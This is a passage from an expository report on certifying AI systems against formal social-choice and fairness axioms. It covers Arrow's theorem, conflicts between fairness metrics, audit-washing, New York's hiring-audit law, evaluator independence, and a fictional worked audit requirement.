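The strictness of the neutrality test partly reconciles these two figures. The test renamed the options in 50 ways for each profile and counted a single failure as a violation. If the network's errors had been random, around 90% of profiles would have failed, so the errors must cluster in certain profiles. The networks also did better on some axioms than on others, and none violated Pareto efficiency in any of the tests. An auditor could not have predicted this pattern from the accuracy figure or from proofs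 about plurality.

Proofs about a network's structure are more useful because they hold however the network is trained. One of the three designs averages the voters' ballots before processing them, so it satisfies anonymity for every profile. The researchers made the same network neutral by running it on every renaming of the options and averaging the results, which takes at most 120 runs for five options. The other two designs don't average the ballots, and making them anonymous in the same way would mean running them on every order of up to 55 voters, or about 10⁷³ runs. With a sample of 120 reorderings and renamings, they satisfied anonymity in only 86% to 90% of profiles.

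An auditor could certify some chatbots in this way. Suppose the university chatbot from earlier removed its stakeholders' names from their preferences and shuffled the list before every answer. Then the chance of any answer could not depend on who stated which preference. An auditor could verify this by reading a few lines of code, without knowing anything about the language model.

A laboratory can also penalize violations during training, but this gives no such guarantee. A plain network that Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained to satisfy several axioms, including anonymity, still violated anonymity in 22% of profiles. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such soft constraints may fail silently. They describe auction networks that are penalized during training for the most a bidder could gain by lying. The training program has to search for the most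 profitable lie, and if it misses that lie, the network seems to reward honesty even though bidders can still gain by lying. Auditors still need to measure violation rates for any property that training only encourages.

### The records behind a certificate

To certify a training method, an auditor would first need the feedback data, including who made each judgment. Totals for each pair of answers are not enough, because different sets of rankings can produce the same totals. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers red, green, blue and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them green, red, blue and the other half rank them in reverse, but red is the first choice of half the annotators in the first case and of none in the second. This is why Kim and colleagues can promise only approximate proportionality.

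The auditor would also need to know how many people judged each pair. If only one person did, every recorded preference is unanimous, and Pareto optimality would require the reward model to match every judgment. With several judges per pair, the auditor could keep some unanimous pairs out of the training data and check whether the reward model ranks them as the judges did.

The next requirement is a record of how the laboratory recruited, instructed and excluded annotators. If all the annotators are young graduates, a reward model can match every unanimous preference among them and still rank answers in a way that most users would reject.

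The auditor would then read the training code, because small choices in it can determine whether a theorem applies. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail when the comparisons differ in length, even if their directions are evenly spread. A single line of code that rescales them all to the same length could therefore determine whether the auditor can certify the method.

Last, the auditor would need evidence that this code and data produced the deployed model. The cryptographic proofs described earlier can show which model gave an answer, but not how the company trained it. For a small reward model, the auditor could repeat the training and compare the scores on new pairs, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Nasipuri and colleagues' second program took about 12 minutes on the Habermas machine data. Repeating the full training of a large language model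 would cost far too much, so the company might instead save copies of the model at regular intervals and rerun a few stretches of training that the auditor picks at random. Without such a check, the certificate would apply to a method the company may never have used on the model it sells.

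## What happens when the required axioms conflict?

No system can satisfy every axiom in some sets, even if each axiom sounds reasonable on its own. If a regulator required such a set, an auditor would have to fail every system and would learn nothing about the systems from those failures.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result of this kind is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1951. It concerns rules that turn several people's rankings into one overall ranking, as an AI system might do with reviewers' rankings of grant proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

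- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

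With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair fails on the earlier ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the result is a cycle. The Borda rule avoids cycles, but where voters rank c can change the order of a and b in the result, which breaks independence.

An auditor who had to judge a ranking system against all five conditions could reach an adverse conclusion without running a test. Companies could also cite Arrow's theorem to excuse violations that a better system would avoid.

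Grading the axioms instead of passing or failing them helps only if the regulator relaxes the right one. Sana and colleagues prove that a rule with a perfect independence score and a unanimity score above zero on every profile is a dictatorship. A regulator who insists on perfect independence therefore gains nothing by setting a very low pass mark for unanimity.

Working from a sample of people's preferences, as AI developers usually do, does not avoid the conflict. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves a similar impossibility for methods that use such samples, based on probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency and independence, plus a convergence condition.

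### Participation and the majority's choice

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Many people would want a system to choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least 4 options and 25 voters, no rule that picks a single winner can always do this and also satisfy participation. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) shows that 12 voters are enough, using a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

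One of their arguments needs 17 voters but is easy to follow. It starts with ten voters: two with the ballot a, b, d, c; two with d, c, a, b; three with b, d, c, a; and three with c, a, b, d.

1. Suppose the rule picks a or b. Two voters with the ballot a, b, c, d then join. The winner must still be a or b, or one of them would have done better to stay silent.
2. If the winner is now a, add three voters with the ballot a, c, b, d. Their favourite was already winning, so a must still win. But c now beats every other option by 8 votes to 7.
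3. If the winner after step 1 is b, add five voters with the ballot b, a, c, d. By the same reasoning b must still win, but a now beats b and c by 9 votes to 8 and d by 12 to 5.
4. If the rule picks c or d at the start, swap a with d and b with c. The ten ballots stay the same, so the argument works again.

Whether the axioms conflict depends on the number of options and voters. With three options, a known rule satisfies both axioms. With four options and up to 11 voters, the solver produced a rule that satisfies both, in the form of a table of about 1.2 million entries. A regulator could therefore require both axioms of a system that picks among four options for a panel of ten, but not of one that does so for a whole city.

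Choosing at random resolves the conflict only if the participation axiom is weakened. Maximal lotteries, described earlier, satisfy both axioms if participation requires only that staying silent never gives voters a lottery they would be sure to prefer, however strongly they feel about each option. If participation requires that voting leave them at least as well off however strongly they feel, the conflict returns at 12 voters.

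Regulators could run a draft list of axioms through a solver before adopting it. If the solver finds that no rule satisfies all the axioms in some small case the system must handle, the list is unusable. Even if a rule exists for small cases, there may be none for larger ones.

### Why fair error rates conflict

The COMPAS tool scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that the two findings are compatible and that the gap in errors follows from the equal accuracy.

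For each group, let p be the base rate, meaning the share of people who reoffend. The precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it does flag. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula is just a way of counting people. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups:

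| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

No algorithm can change the last row while the base rates, precision and miss rate stay the same. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

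Equalizing the error rates between groups leaves a gap in precision. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common threshold gives two groups false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%, and precision of 73.1% and 68.5%. Lowering the second group's threshold brings its false positive and miss rates roughly level with the first group's. But the formula implies that its precision falls to about 54%, so a flag is much less likely to be correct in the second group than in the first.

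The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a stricter result for tools that give each person a probability. Such a tool can meet three conditions at once only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: the scores are calibrated in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. With equal base rates, a tool can meet all three by giving everyone the same score, which is another case of empty compliance.

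### Choosing one criterion

One way to resolve the conflict is to require a single criterion and explain why it matters most. The best argument for this is that some of the conflicting criteria may not measure unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that a higher false positive rate in one group does not mean that its members face an unfairly higher risk of error. Miscalibrated scores or unjustified differences in thresholds would be evidence of such unfairness, but different base rates produce unequal false positive rates even when neither problem is present.

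*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose the police arrested 500 more people from group A who would not reoffend, and the tool flagged none of them. The group's false positive rate would halve to 0.10, but the same 100 people would be wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova argues that error rates still matter because they can translate directly into punishment. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the example serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B. If a flag brings help, such as extra tutoring for a struggling student, the miss rate matters more. A regulator therefore has to justify the choice separately for each use.

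Independence is the easiest of Arrow's conditions to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify it, and the condition can exclude relevant information, such as voters' opinions of a third candidate who is on the ballot.

### Allowing small gaps

Impossibility theorems usually concern exact equality, which few regulators need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) suggests that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. With small tolerances and moderately different base rates, it finds many possible models that roughly equalize precision, miss rates and false positive rates across groups, and it confirms this on five real datasets. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) gives a method for adjusting a model's decisions to satisfy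 three conflicting criteria as nearly as possible.

The formula shows when this works. With the COMPAS base rates, a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, the false positive rates are 20.8% and 12.8%. If precision is instead 82% in the first group and 78% in the second, the false positive rates become 18.3% and 14.4%, and the gaps in precision, miss rate and false positive rate are all below 5 points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same precisions and miss rate leave a gap of about 12 points between the false positive rates. A regulator can do this calculation before anyone builds a model.

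A tool can also meet a tolerance by identifying fewer reoffenders. At base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool with 80% precision that identifies only a fifth of reoffenders in each group has false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%, which is within a 5-point tolerance. The standard therefore also needs a minimum level of performance. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as tolerances shrink towards zero, a tool can meet them only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

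In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) propose keeping all the conflicting metrics, because each reflects some group's idea of fairness and dropping one leaves that group unrepresented. They want standards to define acceptable ranges and document the values behind each metric. An audit needs these ranges to reach a result, because without them a company could publish a dozen metrics and fail none.

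### Limiting the cases

Arrow's theorem assumes that people might have any preferences, but some systems will never face most of the possible profiles. Suppose residents are choosing a low, medium or high subsidy for a bus route, and each has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting then always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. Majority voting also meets Arrow's other conditions, provided the permitted profiles are varied enough.

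This is the only approach here that keeps the other axioms exactly as written. But the auditor's opinion then covers only consultations of that kind, and the auditor must check that real consultations fit the pattern. If the residents are also choosing the route, their preferences no longer lie on one line, and cycles usually return. The equivalent for fairness criteria would be approving a tool only for populations whose groups have similar base rates, which would exclude many places where people worry about discrimination.

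### Conditions of admission

Some properties may be too important to trade off against others. Syed and colleagues compare their criteria to the secret ballot, which nobody defends by arguing that it measures opinion more accurately than open voting. They think a binding public vote should use only procedures that people can check, and that only those procedures should be compared on quality. They would reject an AI mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, however good its results, just as they would reject an accurate vote count that nobody could audit.

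This approach suits properties that are valuable only if everyone can rely on them. For example, a developer cannot make up for a dictatorial rule with a better Pareto efficiency score. But absolute conditions can also conflict with one another, and they allow no tolerance that could resolve the conflict. Regulators should therefore adopt a set of such conditions only after someone has produced a rule that meets them all, as Syed and colleagues did for their seven.

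For most standards, the best compromise is probably a short list of such conditions plus one justified outcome criterion with a tolerance. The auditor could report other metrics without using them to pass or fail the system.

### Who should choose?

A company that chose its own criteria after seeing its results could pick whichever ones it passed. An auditor has no authority to settle a moral disagreement, and may want to please the client. Bachmann and colleagues propose that, before development begins, the people a system affects should decide what it must achieve to be deployed. Stakeholders would select a small set of metrics by multi-winner voting, which can give minorities a share of the choices, and set each metric's threshold by a median rule.

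For example, five stakeholders might propose maximum violation rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%. The median is 2%, and it would stay at 2% even if the person who proposed 50% asked for 100%. The average is 11.7%, and any one person could move it by exaggerating.

One objection is that this moves the aggregation problem up one level, because someone must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how much weight each gets and which voting rule to use. Bachmann and colleagues say these questions should be settled democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice, but the council would also need a procedure. In practice the regress stops at a body with legal authority, such as a legislature.

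Moving the problem up a level can still make it easier. Possible values of a single threshold lie on a line, so people's preferences about it are likely to be single-peaked. If they are, choosing the median of people's preferred values avoids Arrow's impossibility result.

Setting several thresholds by vote is harder. Suppose three stakeholders vote on the largest acceptable gaps in precision, miss rate and false positive rate. Each wants two of the gaps to be zero and would accept any gap in the third, a different one for each person. Any one person's demands can be met. But two of the three people want zero for each gap, so the median vote is zero for all three gaps. With unequal base rates, only a tool that never flags anyone wrongly could comply. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing metrics and thresholds together, so someone would have to check that the winning combination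 is possible before an auditor could use it.

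## Would formal criteria reduce audit-washing or make it easier?

Even with consistent axioms and sensible thresholds, an audit can make a system look more accountable than it is, which critics call audit-washing. A formal criterion rules out one form of this, in which nobody can say what would have counted as failing. But it does not by itself stop a company from choosing what the auditor examines, paying the auditor or ignoring the result. An exact number can also make a weak audit look more convincing.

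### The case against AI audits

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) helped popularize the term "audit-washing", which they liken to "greenwashing". They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless, and at worst gives a company an excuse for the harm the audit should have reduced.

Goodman and Trehu's main example is the civil rights audit that Facebook (now Meta) commissioned in 2018. One of the two lead auditors was a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the auditors' final report in 2020 harshly criticized the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Goodman and Trehu think the auditors showed the necessary independence. But no standard defined what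 would count as a failure, and nobody could make the company act on the findings.

They also describe the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a case with a company. These assessments compare the company's conduct with its own goals. One suggested that Google had complied perfectly, even though courts ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

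*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in other fields, such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that nearly all had specific standards, such as the federal standard for organic food. It warns against imitating audits of companies' environmental and social performance, which cover so many vague goals that a certificate may mean very little.

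Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reached a similar view in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), for which they surveyed 152 people involved in AI audits or related work and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommend independent audits against clearly defined standards, with public disclosure of the key findings.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more wary of standards, arguing in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a growing collection of inconsistent standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies may ignore many of the standards. They want a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date. In a requirement based on an axiom such as justified representation, the axiom's definition will not go out of date, but the rest may, including the method for working out what people approve of and the choice of test cases.

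### What a formal criterion can fix

These critics describe five weaknesses that can turn an audit into audit-washing.

| Weakness | Example | Effect of a formal criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined criteria | Meta's civil rights audit had no benchmark for success or failure | Removes most of the ambiguity |
| Missing access | METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident | Shows which tests the auditor could not run |
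| Scope chosen by the company | Clearview AI publicized its accuracy while facing lawsuits over its data | None, unless the requirement also fixes the scope |
| Auditors who depend on the company | HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled how a hired consultant's audit reached the public | Leaves the incentive in place, but lets others recalculate the result |
| No consequences | Meta was free to reject its auditors' proposals | None, unless a law attaches a consequence to failure |

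An exact definition helps most with ambiguity, because anyone with the data can recalculate the result. To allow this for justified representation, the auditor would have to publish people's approvals, without names if necessary, or give them to a second auditor.

A formal criterion also makes missing access easier to notice. If the company provides only old records, for example, the auditor can report that it could not test participation and decline to give an opinion on it. With a criterion such as "the system respects its users", an auditor could write a favourable report from almost any evidence.

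Formal criteria do much less about scope. Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, according to what it called the ACLU's methodology. Even if that figure was right, it didn't show whether the company had obtained its photographs of people's faces lawfully. A developer could similarly have an auditor test its system against an axiom using uncontroversial consultations about parks, then advertise the result to councils that need help with bitter disputes over housing. The requirement can prevent this by specifying which cases to test, provided someone other than the developer writes it.

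Gaps in scope can also arise without any attempt to mislead. For years, the US standards agency's regular facial recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, so they did not reveal that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

An exact criterion leaves less room for leniency to an auditor who wants to please a client, but it still leaves some. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) mentions the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most flattering result. For justified representation, this would be easiest to do when inferring approvals from text. Suppose there are eight defensible ways to infer them, and a system that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing under each. If the results were independent, the chance of at least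 one pass would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Real methods would tend to agree, so the chance would be lower, but the auditor could still try several and report one that gives a pass. Fixing the method in advance prevents this.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

The main objection to formal criteria is that a system can meet a criterion exactly without achieving the criterion's purpose. In NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI, warned that New York's bias audits could approve "nonsensical" hiring programs that are little better than a random choice. The city's metric compares groups' selection rates, so a tool that chose at random would, with enough candidates, get almost perfect ratios, even though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

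*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) explains the general problem. Nobody can observe creditworthiness, need or fairness directly, so people measure something observable and assume it stands for the concept. A measure is valid if it captures that concept. Axioms make a measure's results consistent, but they do not make the measure valid.

Their account of validity has several parts, and an auditor could apply three of them to justified representation as a measure of whether a council gave the public a fair hearing:

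- Content validity: does the measure cover everything important about the concept? Justified representation ignores whether a comment states its supporters' case well or badly.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other good measures? If a survey found that commenters felt just as ignored when the selection passed as when it failed, the axiom would be a doubtful measure of a fair hearing.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people start to use the measure? If a lobby recruited 250 people to join the 1,000 commenters and approve the same comment, its group would be exactly large enough (1,250/5 = 250) to be owed representation.

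A formula can also hide a contested choice. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to identify patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

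Calibration, one of the fairness criteria defined earlier, compares scores with an outcome Y, so the audit result depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. With the same formula, this algorithm could pass if Y were cost but would fail if Y were illness.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to include a "power test" with four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
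2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
3. Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

They accept that auditors should not make policy. The audit would record who made it, so that legislators, courts and the people affected could object. For the council's system, the first answer would name whoever chose justified representation over a stricter axiom and decided that residents who wrote nothing would not count. An auditor can check that this record exists and is accurate without judging those choices.

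The objection is strongest when the public sees only a verdict, such as "certified fair". People who read the definition can challenge the choice of definition more easily if it is written as a formula. Researchers could expose the health algorithm because it had an explicit target, which they could compare with patients' health. If its developer had promised only to "direct care to those who would benefit most", the researchers would first have had to establish what that meant.

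Companies can game vague criteria too. Google's privacy assessment is one example, and a company can often meet a duty to take "reasonable measures" by writing a longer policy. A formal criterion is usually better, as long as the definition appears beside the verdict in the audit report and the auditor also tests for empty compliance. For a hiring tool, the auditor would check whether its scores predict job performance at all.

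### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, provides the best evidence on how an exact metric works when the duties around it are weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied the law about four months after enforcement began. Acting as job seekers, 155 students looked for the bias audits and notices that employers must publish. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

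Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice telling candidates about the software. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of less qualified workers.

We cannot tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software whose output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. Two employers could use the same program, but only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance",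 because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied. When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the federal rule of thumb. But auditors in a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below it. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

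Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose that half of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8. If employers published 30% of the good audits and 2% of the bad ones, the public would see 15 good audits and one bad one.

The exactness of the metric may have made this worse, because a vague report would have been safer to publish, though much less informative. A ratio below 0.8 has no consequences under the city's law, but a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. An employer might reasonably risk the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day rather than publish such a ratio.

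A fixed formula did help researchers. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, in a single dataset. The work took six people hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that, once they allowed for missing demographic data, the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom the tool selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected 42. The women's impact ratio is 0.84. Another 40 candidates did not state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If those 40 were 20 women and 20 men, and all ten selected were men, the true ratio would be (42/120)/(60/120) = 0.70.

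The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's enforcement agency had found one. The Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

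The two reviews covered different companies, so the Comptroller's figure cannot be used to estimate how many employers in the student study broke the law. But it does suggest that some of the employers that disclosed nothing were not complying. The agency had relied on complaints, and rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, let alone whether the law covers it.

The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale expects in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that it will enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively, with more money and staff. But better enforcement would not widen the law's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, concludes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

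Auditors could calculate the formula in New York's law and outsiders could compare the results, as a formal criterion is supposed to allow. The law's problems came from letting employers decide whether it applied to them and hold the only public copies of their audits. A law that required justified representation on the same terms would probably have the same problems.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

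Independence rules most commonly ban direct financial conflicts. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms for outsiders who evaluate frontier AI from inside the companies. The letter states that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators should have full editorial control.

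Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's more detailed operating rules leave large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also cannot remove the evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a critical report. That fear is hard to remove while companies choose who gets access, even if everyone declares every payment.

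The supply of outside evaluators is also small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Developers had done 68% of these themselves. The same few outside organizations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats independence as a matter of degree, and a formal criterion can reduce how much independence an audit needs. If the data are public, a rival auditor or a critic can recalculate the result, so an evaluator hoping the company will hire them risks being caught if they report a fail as a pass. For tests that only an invited evaluator can run, such as tests of participation, the public still has to trust the evaluator. A regulator could reduce the company's influence over these evaluators by assigning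 them and paying them from a levy on the industry.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate audit by an independent auditor can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to find out how often outside evaluations lead to action. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

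| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Possible safety hazards by the developers' own published frameworks, in an identifiable model or company | 211 |
| Of those 211, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The study counted a company as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. By that standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

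Because the definition is strict, 14% is a lower limit. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. It may also have good reasons not to describe a security measure publicly. But outsiders cannot tell an unannounced fix from no fix, the same difficulty Wright and colleagues had in New York. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend formally requiring companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and let someone verify the fixes, as regulators already do in fields such as drugs and transport.

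Exact criteria would make it easier to write duties to fix violations, because each violation comes with a specific case. A regulator could give the company a month to repair the system and then have the auditor rerun that case. The company could pass by adding an exception for that case alone, so the auditor would also need to test new cases drawn at random.

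## What would one complete requirement look like?

This section uses a fictional case. A company publishes 20 conduct rules for its AI assistant and claims that they represent the 1,000 people it consulted. It asks a third-party auditor to confirm the claim.

AI laboratories have run consultations of about this size. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the winning rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI used the rankings to revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Lawfare, only these two laboratories publish stand-alone documents that specify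 the values they train into their models. Neither laboratory promised that its consultation would satisfy an axiom, but an auditor would have to deal with consultations like these.

In the fictional case, the assistant receives the 20 rules as written instructions with every question. Each person consulted also wrote a short comment, and the software adds the ten most relevant to the question. The auditor can therefore remove one person's input without retraining the model.

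### A first draft

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Norm | Every large enough group that agrees on a rule gets at least one rule it supports, and nobody loses by taking part. |
| Decision covered | The choice of 20 rules from 60 candidates, and the answers of version 3.1 of the assistant |
| People who count | The 1,000 people consulted, all with equal weight |
| Preference data | A ballot on which each person marks the rules they most want, up to five of the 60, and that person's comment |
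| Measure | Part one: the size of the largest group whose members all marked the same omitted rule and none of the 20, multiplied by 20/1,000. Part two: the share of paired trials in which a person clearly prefers the answer produced without their input |
| Limit | Part one: below 1. Part two: 1%, with the whole 95% interval below it |
| Sampling plan | Part one: all ballots. Part two: three real questions per person, drawn at random from those for which the assistant used that person's comment |
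| Access | The ballots, the program that selects the rules, the question logs, and the ability to run version 3.1 with one person's input removed |
| Safeguards | The company sends the auditor a hash of the ballots before counting them. Participants confirm their ballots directly to the auditor. The auditor reviews deleted proposals before the vote, chooses the test questions, and checks that the tested version is the one in public use. |
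| Failure | Part one: an omitted rule and a list of at least 50 people who marked it and none of the 20. Part two: 42 or more violations in 3,000 trials |

The auditor reviews the deletions first because if a company deletes an awkward proposal before the vote, nobody can mark it and the auditor cannot count its supporters. De and colleagues note that a pass on their version of justified representation covers only alternatives that participants proposed. In the Anthropic exercise, participants made 1,127 proposals and moderators kept 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet.

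Participants in that exercise cast about 34 votes each. If 50 people wanted the same omitted rule, only about six would have voted on it, and an auditor would probably miss the group. In the fictional case, everyone votes on all 60 candidates.

The five-mark limit makes it possible for the claim to fail. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share of one opinion group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The median score was 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each group. With agreement that common and no limit on marks, almost everyone would support at least one of 20 rules, so justified representation would hold for nearly any selection. Their score also favours consensus over proportionality. A rule supported by everyone in one group and 30% of the other scores 0.30, far below the cut-off of about 0.72.

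After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so participants did not vote on the final wording. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants either. The fictional company avoids this problem by putting the exact wording of each rule on the ballot.

The clause on who counts limits the claim to people the company chose to consult. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed users of its own model in 159 countries. Leaving out non-users can change the results. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of 51,993 Americans, 70% of people who did not use AI worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day.

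The access clause requires more than most companies now give, but there are precedents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes arrangements under which METR and three other outside organizations work in a secure on-site environment.

### Part one: the rules

With 20 rules and 1,000 people, each rule "costs" 1,000/20 = 50 people. The largest group that marked the same omitted rule and none of the chosen 20 has 38 members, who wanted the assistant to ask before remembering anything personal. The measure is

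38 × 20/1,000 = 0.76,

which is below 1, so the claim passes.

The claim can pass even if some people got nothing they wanted. If 110 people marked none of the 20 rules, the claim would still pass, because no 50 of them agree on an omitted rule.

The result also depends on weighting everyone equally. Survey researchers often give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in their sample, as Anthropic did in its survey of Americans. If the 38 people had an average weight of 1.4, they would count as about 53 people. The measure would be 1.06, and the claim would fail. The requirement must therefore set the weights before anyone sees the ballots.

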